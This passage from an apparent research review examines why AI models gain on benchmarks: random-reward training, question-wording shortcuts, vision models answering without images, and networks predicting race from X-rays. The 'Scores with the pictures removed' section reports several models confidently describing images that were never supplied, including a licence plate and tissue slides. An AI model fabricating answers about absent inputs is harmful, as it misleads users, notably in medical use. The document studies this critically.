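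In place of the older explanations, Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, perfect rewards would put the correct answers' rewards above the group average by a total of c(G − c)/G. The expected loss from random rewards is the same amount. With 16 answers, it is 4 if 8 are correct and 3 if 12 are. A model that is usually right therefore loses less, which may explain why its scores fluctuate less during training. But because the expected loss always equals the full advantage, correct answers still get no advantage on average, so the proposal doesn't explain why scores improve.

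Chen's group also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that training on random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. Oertell's group attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and evaluation. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, consider the cause unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

### Inside the retrained model

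If training on random rewards helped the model retrieve stored answers, its internal values should show signs of this. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for those signs by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy that Shao's group had trained on uninformative rewards.

Yan and colleagues first measured how well Qwen predicted text as training on incorrect rewards continued. On MATH-500, it became better at predicting the correct answers but worse at predicting the problems and answers together. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers interpreted Qwen's results as a sign that it was learning to go directly from the question to a memorised answer.

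They then located the change in layers 18 to 20, in the units that process each position after attention. Training had raised accuracy on a set of supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions from 78% to 98%. Restoring these units to their original parameters lowered it to 86%, removing 12 of the 20 points gained. Accuracy on questions that the model had answered consistently barely changed.

The weakness is in how they chose the leaked questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a question would also meet that definition if training had led the model to switch to Python or put its answer in the right place. Oddly, the original model could also score 78% on questions selected because it had got them wrong. It may already have been able to answer many of them under slightly different conditions.

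A more selective test by Yan and colleagues gives an idea of how much retrieval might explain. They trained a probe to recognise questions that seemed to trigger recall, and weakened the suspect units only when the probe gave a high score.

| Questions | Times the probe fired | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
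| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |

The intervention undid 19 of the 128 new successes, or about 15%. Recall may account for a larger share, because the intervention only halved the activity of 50 units, but this result is far from showing that most of the gain was recall. The unchanged scores on newer tests are less informative than they seem, because the probe never fired on those tests and so the researchers changed nothing.

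Contamination does not easily explain the gains on MinervaMath. Yan and colleagues treat the test as contaminated because uninformative rewards raised scores on it so much. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each MinervaMath question, it completed only one of the 272 exactly. Either the model had learned the answers without the questions, or a large gain can occur without memorisation.

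### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The three main explanations can all be partly right. They differ in what they predict, as the following table shows.

| Observation | Code-style reasoning | Memorised answers | Poor baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different prompt raises the score without training | Explains it if the prompt induces code | Explains it if the prompt aids recall | Explains it |
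| Incorrect rewards still work when code earns nothing | Does not explain it | Explains it | Explains it |
| Gains are small on AIME 2025 | Needs a further reason | Explains it | Needs a further reason |
| Gains are large on MinervaMath | Could explain it | Hard to reconcile | Could explain it |
| Most Llama and OLMo models do not gain | Explains it | Explains it | Could explain it, since they had no default system prompt |

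The poor baseline is the easiest explanation to test. Before training, researchers would try many prompts, allow long answers and check by hand that the scoring program reads them correctly. They would then test every trained model the same way. If the gain from random rewards shrinks to a point or two, the poor baseline accounted for most of it.

If a substantial gain remains, researchers could test whether it comes from recall or a better method. For each MATH-500 problem, mathematicians could write a new one that requires the same method and is equally hard, but has different wording and a different answer. Researchers would then score the same models on both sets, before and after training. A gain on only the original problems would suggest recall, while a gain on both sets would suggest a better method. This test would avoid the main weakness of the arithmetic experiment, which used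 problems that were both new and of a different kind.

The most direct experiment would control the model's training data. OLMo suits this because its data are public. Researchers could continue its pretraining in four versions: with MATH-500 problems and their answers, with code-style solutions to other problems, with both, and with neither. They would then train all four with random rewards. If only the versions trained on MATH-500 improved, contamination would be the cause, and if only those trained on code-style solutions improved, Shao's account would be right.

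Settling the disagreement about clipping requires less new methodology. Researchers would need to train models with and without the clipping rule, using many random seeds and the same number of updates in each run. One of Shao's runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 chips, so 20 runs would take about 20 days on the same hardware. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that future studies routinely include random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control.

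## Image questions answered without the image

In March 2026 a group led from Stanford University reported a result for images similar to Qwen's success on truncated mathematics problems. Leading AI models kept most of their usual scores on tests about photographs, videos and medical scans without being given the images. This makes the tests poor evidence of visual ability. Removing the images cannot show whether the models also ignore the images they do receive.

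### Word cues in a test of argument

The standard example of a benchmark shortcut comes from text. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a test that gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

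BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, got 77% right in its best run. The average for people without training was 80%. Niven and Kao distrusted the score because the task requires knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied, and BERT had only 1,210 training examples. (The median of their 20 runs was 71%, and five runs failed to learn anything.)

They found that the word "not" appeared more often in right warrants than in wrong ones. In 64% of the items only one warrant contained it, and choosing that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Other common words, such as "is" and "are", were weaker clues. They then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the arguments, and its best run still scored 71%.

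That experiment shows that the cues are enough for a good score, but not that BERT relied on them when it had the whole argument. Niven and Kao tested this by adding a mirror image of every item. They negated the claim, so the Google example now said that Google is a harmful monopoly, and this made the wrong warrant the right one. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and be right exactly once. BERT's best score on the mirrored test was 53%, and its average was 50%.

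### Scores with the pictures removed

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They first asked 200 questions about pictures that did not exist, such as what was written on a licence plate. On average, the models answered confidently, without mentioning that the picture was missing, more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas plate, BYR 3342. Asked to identify the tissue on an absent microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. The researchers call such an invented picture a mirage. Mirages are a hazard whatever their cause, because an upload can fail without the user noticing. When the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose absent medical images, it named diseases far more often than it reported normal findings.

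The researchers then ran ordinary benchmarks with the pictures left out and the prompts unchanged. They define a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The researchers tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three are general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three are medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

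These percentages look worse than they are because the formula gives credit for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 71%. Subtracting the chance score from both accuracies gives a fairer comparison. The paper's counts of correct answers allow this calculation for some of the models, taking chance as 25% on MMMU-Pro (four options) and 20% on MicroVQA (five options).

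| Model and benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that in every case the models scored more points without images than they gained from having them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1 on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Perhaps the counts come from a separate run.

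Even after the correction, much remains to be explained. MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 got nearly half of the rest right without the images. Some of this is probably contamination, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's scores on the two tests where the researchers tried it. Some is legitimate knowledge. When a question gives a patient's age and symptoms, a model can often name the likely disease without the scan.

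### A text-only model and the radiologists

*Mirage* reports results on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model with 3 billion parameters and no way to process images scored higher on the held-out test than all the frontier models in the comparison. It also beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

Asadi and colleagues had fine-tuned this model, a version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's training set, with the X-rays removed. It could therefore have learned which findings the question-writers asked about most and how they phrased true and false options. The test questions came from the same source, so they followed the same patterns. Memorised test answers are unlikely to explain the model's performance, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA and the researchers used a private test set as well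 as a public one.

The experiment is equivalent to training BERT on the warrants alone, and it supports the same conclusion, that the wording of the questions contains enough information for a high score. It does not show that an untrained text model can beat radiologists, or that reading X-rays is easy. The comparison with the frontier models is also weak evidence of how well those models read images, because they are general-purpose systems and the small model was trained on the wording of one benchmark. It would be more informative to compare the small model with a version of it fine-tuned on the same questions with the X-rays included.

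### Cleaning a benchmark

The remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose, B-Clean, removes the questions that models can answer blind:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, and delete whatever else it can answer.
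4. Test all the models, with images, on what is left.

They applied this to three benchmarks and three models, without the optional step.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
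| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, so the choice of questions can determine which model looks best. But B-Clean removes too many questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would remove about half the questions from a flawless benchmark. Asadi and colleagues themselves say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

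The cleaned scores are also good evidence that the models use images on MMMU-Pro, which the paper does not emphasise. All three models got every remaining question wrong without the picture. A model that ignored pictures would score zero if it repeated its earlier answers, and about 25% on MMMU-Pro if it guessed afresh. The models scored between 67% and 73% on MMMU-Pro. On MicroVQA they scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, so those scores are not evidence that they used the images.

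### Being able to ignore an input

Asadi and colleagues write, "We do not claim that models never use images." It is easy to confuse being able to answer without an image with never using images, and researchers who work on text had argued about this distinction some years earlier.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) examined natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. On a well-known dataset, RoBERTa was right 70% of the time when given only the second sentence and 91% when given both. Many researchers had taken results like the 70% score to mean that models trained on such data do not reason from the first sentence at all.

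To check whether models given the full input ignore part of it, Srikanth and Rudinger chose examples that simple models could solve from cues in one part and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a sentence that puts her in a green field, but follows from one that puts her in the Sahara. They made 600 such edits by hand. A model that relied on the unedited sentence alone would have kept its old answer and been wrong. RoBERTa, given both sentences, answered 75% to 90% of the examples correctly for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% for the eighth. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score on part of the input is only a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a follow-up with more tasks, found that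 some models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

Suppose a model can answer 50% of a benchmark's questions from the text and 75% with the images. It may use the image only when the text is insufficient, or it may use the image every time, but on most questions the image agrees with what the text suggested. Either way, its mirage score is 67%. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to supply images that disagree with the text, a test similar to Niven and Kao's negated claims.

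### Swapping the X-rays

In June 2026, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues reported this kind of experiment in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested eight systems with public parameters on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five of the systems receive both the X-ray and the question, two are language models that receive only the question, and one is a simple classifier that receives only the X-ray.

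For the 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present, the researchers kept the wording fixed and substituted another patient's X-ray, once so that the correct answer stayed the same and once so that it reversed. A system that read every X-ray correctly would keep its answers after the first swap and reverse them after the second, while a system that ignored the image would keep its answers both times.

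| System | Input | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed: same-answer swap | Correct answers changed: opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
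| RAD-DINO classifier | X-ray | 72.2% (1,852 questions) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the five vision-language models clearly use the X-ray but often misread it, which is why they kept about half of their correct answers when it was swapped for one with the opposite answer. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medical images, answered Yes to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it was reversed, so it was reacting to the images without reading them. Repeating the test on 1,380 questions about another hospital's X-rays would have sorted the systems the same way.

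MedGemma-27B-text was given no X-rays but outscored two systems that were, so accuracy alone does not show that a system used the image. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was present because it nearly always answers Yes. When the researchers compared only questions that need the image and weighted Yes and No cases equally, Gemma-4-26B beat it by 10.4 points.

The audit also shows that removing the image can be misleading, because it measures a model's default answers and how well they happen to suit the test. The swaps show that Qwen3-VL-32B's answers depend on the X-ray, yet it kept 64% of its correct answers on the finding questions with no image, which alone would suggest that it largely ignores the image. When the researchers supplied a photograph of a cat instead, the three models that use images either declined to answer or answered No. (Gemma usually replied that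 there was no chest.) Their accuracy on the questions they answered was therefore the share of those questions whose correct answer was No.

Masking gave less decisive results. The researchers blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding and, for comparison, a region of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position in the other half of the chest. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers when the marked region was hidden and 15.3% when the comparison region was. The figures were 29.8% and 9.6% for Gemma-4-26B, and 17.5% and 13.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B. So these models rely partly on the marked region. But the RAD-DINO classifier, which uses only the image, changed only 6.3% of its answers when the marked region was hidden. An answer that doesn't change under masking may therefore still come from the image, for example from signs of the disease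 outside the marked region.

Radiologists also took the test, and how they compared with the systems depended on the mix of questions. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. On another 80 cases, all with the finding, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering Yes every time.

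The swaps also have a weakness, because two patients differ in more than the finding being tested. A model might base its answer on a tube or pacemaker that often accompanies the disease, and X-rays also contain information that radiologists do not see, such as signs of a patient's race. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest editing a single X-ray so that only the finding changes. They did not test any of the four models in *Mirage*, so we still don't know how much those models rely on medical images. The swaps require only a system's answers, so anyone with access to a closed model could run them.

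### Worse scores when told to guess

One result in *Mirage* has no agreed explanation. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three benchmarks without the images. In one version, they did not mention that the image was missing. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks in the second version, although the available information was the same and telling the model about the missing image might have been expected to help, or at least do no harm. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the model did better in the first version in 23, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

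A split of 23 to 5 is unlikely to be luck. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as though an image were present. If so, developers who look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess will miss many of them.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model without the image sometimes answers from the text alone and sometimes forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. They looked for these two processes in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. With the image supplied, they trained probes on the models' internal values to recognise answers that closely matched what the model said without it. Simple probes were right 75% and 72% of the time on radiology questions, but only 57% to 68% of the time on two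 other benchmarks, where chance is 50%. They attribute the difference to a mixture of the two processes in the other benchmarks, where a person could answer many of the questions from the text. But probes trained only on the questions that seemed to need an image did no better.

The researchers call their account a hypothesis, and the way they labeled answers is another reason for caution. They counted an answer as mirage-like if the model said nearly the same thing with and without the image. That label would also apply if the model guessed correctly without the image and then confirmed its guess by looking at it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the study had no condition with a wrong image, which could have separated the two cases.

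The wording of the prompt may also simply have lowered GPT-5.1's score. The researchers added their warning to instructions that still told the model to answer from the image, so the prompt contradicted itself. It also asked for a written reason, which the other prompt did not. Format changes no larger than these greatly affected how well language models played chess. Describing an imaginary scan may also help a model recall the typical case, as writing out the moves of a game seemed to help GPT-4o. If so, the invented picture may be a useful intermediate step without the model having a separate mode of thought.

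The most helpful experiment would take few resources. Researchers could tell several models that the image is missing in a dozen different wordings, some asking for a guess and others asking the model to imagine and describe the most likely picture before answering. If scores vary as much among these warnings as they do between a warning and no warning, the effect comes from the wording of the prompt. If only the instruction to imagine a picture restores the higher score, the description itself contributes to the score, and researchers could look for the reason inside an open model that behaves the same way.

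## Predicting patients' race from X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee et al., 2022) reported that standard neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists had widely assumed this was almost impossible. By 2026 researchers had found several cues that contribute to the predictions, but no set that fully explains their accuracy.

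Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies. They note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. The networks therefore learned to predict a self-reported label. Anything correlated with that label in American hospitals could help them predict it, from patients' build to the way staff take X-rays.

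The experiments did not test radiologists on the same predictions. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) describe radiologists as "not trained or proven capable" of the task, which is more careful than saying they cannot do it.

### Accuracy within and between hospitals

The study measures success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For Black patients, for example, the AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient from another group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

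The AUC is not the share of correct predictions. A network with an AUC of about 0.965 might correctly flag 90% of Black patients as Black and wrongly flag 10% of other patients. If 7% of all patients were Black, only about 40% of the flagged patients would be Black.

Gichoya and colleagues used three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The collections hold about 680,000 images from 209,000 patients in total. The networks classified patients as Asian, Black or White from chest X-rays, and as Black or White from other types of image. The researchers excluded groups with too few patients. They also excluded Hispanic patients because the collections recorded Hispanic ethnicity inconsistently.

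The researchers also did external validation, which means testing networks on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. A network that had learned the peculiarities of one hospital's images should fail this test.

| Type of image | AUC, same source as training | AUC, different source |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
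| Neck X-ray | 0.91–0.92 | Not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 | Not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | Not tested |

The paper's two figures for hand X-rays are imprecise because that collection has only 691 images. The results for chest X-rays are much firmer. They make a local quirk an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out a practice that most American hospitals share.

### Body build, disease and other proxies

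A network might predict race through a proxy, something that is more common in one group. The researchers measured how well each suspected proxy predicted race without the image. For some proxies, they also checked whether the image network could still predict race among patients who were alike in that respect.

| Suspected proxy | AUC from the proxy alone | AUC from images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index (weight relative to height) | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 within body-mass groups |
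| Recorded diseases | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 on X-rays with no disease found |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 on all mammograms |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 | Above 0.95 on all chest X-rays |

Bone density was another possible explanation, because earlier studies had found that it was higher on average in Black patients. The researchers cut off the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up, but the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. They acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

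In their abstract, Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the predictions are "not due to proxies", a stronger claim than these controls support. Two people with the same body-mass index can look quite different on an X-ray, which shows how fat and muscle are distributed. Weak cues can also add up. About 24 cues with an AUC of 0.65 each would together reach 0.97 if they were independent and their scores followed bell curves. In their discussion, Gichoya and colleagues do allow that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

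### Cropped, filtered and degraded images

To find out which parts of the X-rays indicated race, the researchers divided each image into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference to accuracy, and in most cases one square alone gave almost the same accuracy as the whole image. This rules out dependence on a single organ or on a marker in the corner of the film. Networks were more accurate with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, and most accurate with both.

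A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark and blurs the rest, while a high-pass filter keeps edges and fine texture. Networks trained on images put through either filter could still predict race. Some high-pass images had so little recognisable structure that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Neither coarse shape nor fine texture can therefore be the only source of information about race.

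The predictions' AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. But it fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 on images with added noise, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred ones. The drop with added noise is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that adding noise did not mitigate the ability.

A network trained on filtered images learns to use whatever the filter leaves. The filter experiments therefore show that X-rays contain information about race in several forms, but not which form a network uses when all are available. The results also fit a cause that affects the whole image, such as its brightness or the way a machine processes it. Gichoya and colleagues tested this too, and networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital could still predict race.

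### Brightness, viewpoint and other partial explanations

Burns and colleagues tested whether brightness alone could predict race. For each of 298,827 chest X-rays, they counted how many pixels had each shade of grey and used only those counts to make the prediction. They report a best AUC of 0.77, but their results table appears to swap that model's accuracy and AUC, and the next best AUC is 0.74. Both figures are well above chance but far below what networks achieve with the whole image. The counts also reflect body build, since a larger body absorbs more of the beam.

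The researchers then restricted the data to one model of X-ray machine and to fixed settings for the tube voltage and exposure. Networks given whole images still reached an AUC of 0.99, so they do not need differences in those settings to predict race.

Gichoya's group had noted that in two of their collections all patients went through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race". Lotter (2024) challenged that presumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarize Lotter's paper as showing that technical factors are major contributors to the prediction. One such factor is the view, the direction in which the beam crosses the body. Staff usually X-ray patients from behind if they can stand and from the front if they are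 in bed. If racial groups differ in how often they are X-rayed in bed, the view is a clue to race.

The view can only be a partial clue, though. It has two values, so it could yield an AUC of 0.97 only if it separated the groups almost perfectly, and hospitals do not reserve one view for one race. The machine in Burns's restricted data was a mobile unit, which staff take to the bedside, so most of those images probably had the same view, but the network was no less accurate on them.

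*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. After comparing images of White and Asian patients, it attributes predictions of race largely to non-biological factors, including how staff took the images. This may be right, but describing how two groups of images differ doesn't show how much a network's accuracy depends on those differences.

Findings from other parts of the body also suggest that networks use several cues. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) reports that networks predicted race very accurately from MRI scans of the heart, mostly using regions outside the heart. *Not Color Blind* (2021) reports that networks predicted race from black-and-white maps of the blood vessels in infants' retinas, though researchers had believed these maps contained no information about pigment. The view of a chest X-ray can't explain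 either result.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

In an older case, the search for features got further. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists knew of no visible difference that would explain this. Edward Korot and colleagues later found that a similar network did much worse on eyes with disease of the fovea, the area of sharpest vision, which suggested that the fovea mattered to the prediction.

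In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues listed 14 possible differences between male and female retinas, based on pictures of what such a network responded to. They then measured these differences in photographs they had not used to make the list, and confirmed nine. Five of the nine, including longer and more branched blood vessels in men, were confirmed again in a further set of photographs. Ophthalmologists who had guessed patients' sex no better than chance improved considerably after training on these features.

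Delavari's group tested its hypotheses on new images, which guarded against the after-the-fact pattern-finding that Jeffares and van der Schaar mocked with their count of prime numbers. The five features are real differences that people can learn to see, but nobody has fully determined how much of the network's accuracy they explain.

### Information a model encodes and information it uses

A network trained to predict race is of little medical use. The practical concern is that a network trained to diagnose disease might learn to recognise race as well, and let it influence the diagnosis. Gichoya's group looked for this with a test that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined closely:

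1. Train a network to detect disease.
2. Freeze all its layers except the last, which turns the network's internal values into a diagnosis.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one and train only that layer to predict race.

If the new layer succeeds, the frozen layers encode information about race, meaning that someone can extract it from their values. But the original last layer may not have used that information. Suppose a network sorts shapes by colour using two measurements, x and y, where colour depends on x + y and shape depends on x − y. A new last layer could recover the shape perfectly from x and y, even if shape had no influence on how the network judged colour.

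Glocker and colleagues applied the test to networks that could not have learned anything about race from medical images, and so showed how little it establishes.

| What the frozen layers had learned from | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
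| Nothing (random parameters) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained only on everyday photographs did as well as one trained to diagnose disease. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports a similar pattern in mammograms. Networks trained to measure breast density scored between 0.79 and 0.83 on the test, whether or not their training images included different racial groups.

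These results may also explain why an earlier attempt to predict race did poorly. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had obtained an AUC of only 0.66 from chest X-rays, and Gichoya's group suggested that this was because Jabbour's group had reused a network trained on other collections. Jabbour's group had retrained only the final layers, and freezing layers also led to much lower scores in Glocker's experiments.

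Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the networks' diagnoses depend on race. They trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, and its diagnoses were no more accurate than before, which is consistent with race not helping. They also rebalanced the test patients by race, age and frequency of disease. In CheXpert, this removed the racial differences in how often a network wrongly declared patients healthy. But a difference remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, which the network detected in 72% of affected Black patients and 78% of affected White patients. They found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but warned that their methods could miss a weak effect.

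Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They subtracted the average difference between Black and White patients from the internal values of six networks, then retrained a simple diagnostic classifier on the altered values. If the diagnoses had depended on that difference, removing it should have made them less accurate.

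| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to predict, yet removing it reduced diagnostic accuracy 12 times as much as removing race did. After the subtraction, a more flexible probe could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91, so Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a method that also removes more complicated patterns. Race and sex again mattered least. The simple classifiers in this study may still behave differently from a network trained from start to finish on diagnosis.

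Sutariya and Petersen changed the images to try to reduce the encoded information about race. They trained diagnostic networks on MIMIC-CXR and applied the frozen-layer test to X-rays from Boston and Stanford. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs, or blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, made almost no difference on the Boston images. On the Stanford images, the AUC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59 with cropping and to 0.57 with masking. Relative to chance (0.5), cropping removed about a quarter of the signal and masking nearly half, so some of the information that carries over between hospitals must lie outside the lungs.

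Masking also made diagnosis on the Stanford images less accurate without making it fairer. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.078 before masking and 0.079 after.

A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, co-authored by Gichoya, seems to contradict these results. According to Everyday AI (2024), it found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups, and suggested that they might be using demographic shortcuts. This correlation could have other causes. Kim and colleagues found no matching pattern when they measured dependence on race directly. One of the two networks whose diagnoses depended most on race had the smallest racial gap.

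### Acting before the mechanism is known

Gichoya's group first announced the finding in a 2021 preprint, *Reading Race*, and drew practical conclusions without waiting for an explanation. The published paper calls the ability "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging".

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that diagnostic networks miss disease more often in under-served groups. Building on this finding, Gichoya and colleagues argue that networks that can detect race might be using it as a sign of health or illness, and that a radiologist checking the same image would not notice. Developers could not easily delete this information, because it is spread throughout the image. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend testing every system separately by race, sex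 and age, and recording self-reported race in medical datasets so that such tests are possible.

None of these recommendations depends on knowing the cue. A test that compares missed diagnoses between groups will reveal a disparity whether it comes from bone, brightness or the angle of the beam. It will also reveal disparities unrelated to any hidden ability. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one model's rate of wrongly classifying patients as healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

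The argument is weakest where it moves from models recognising race to models using it. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", although they acknowledge in the same paper that they established no new disparities. Glocker's and Kim's results count against that claim, but not against the case for testing. Glocker's group calls for the same kind of testing, partly because the difference in detecting pleural effusion remained after their corrections.

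Gichoya's group also urges "extreme caution" in any use of deep learning on medical images, but withholding a useful system can also lead to missed diagnoses, because radiologists are in short supply worldwide. By May 2024, American regulators had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024). Testing by group has far smaller drawbacks than a general delay, provided the hospital has enough patients in each group.

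A remedy is harder to choose when the mechanism is unknown. If differences in how staff take X-rays cause the missed diagnoses, hospitals can standardise the procedure or developers can correct for it, and Lotter reports that doing so reduced underdiagnosis. If doctors misdiagnosed some groups more often in the records used for training, someone has to relabel the images. If the gaps mainly reflect how common each disease is in each group, as Kim and colleagues found for race, removing racial information from the network will do little to close them.

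## Frontier models' scores and untrained skills in 2026

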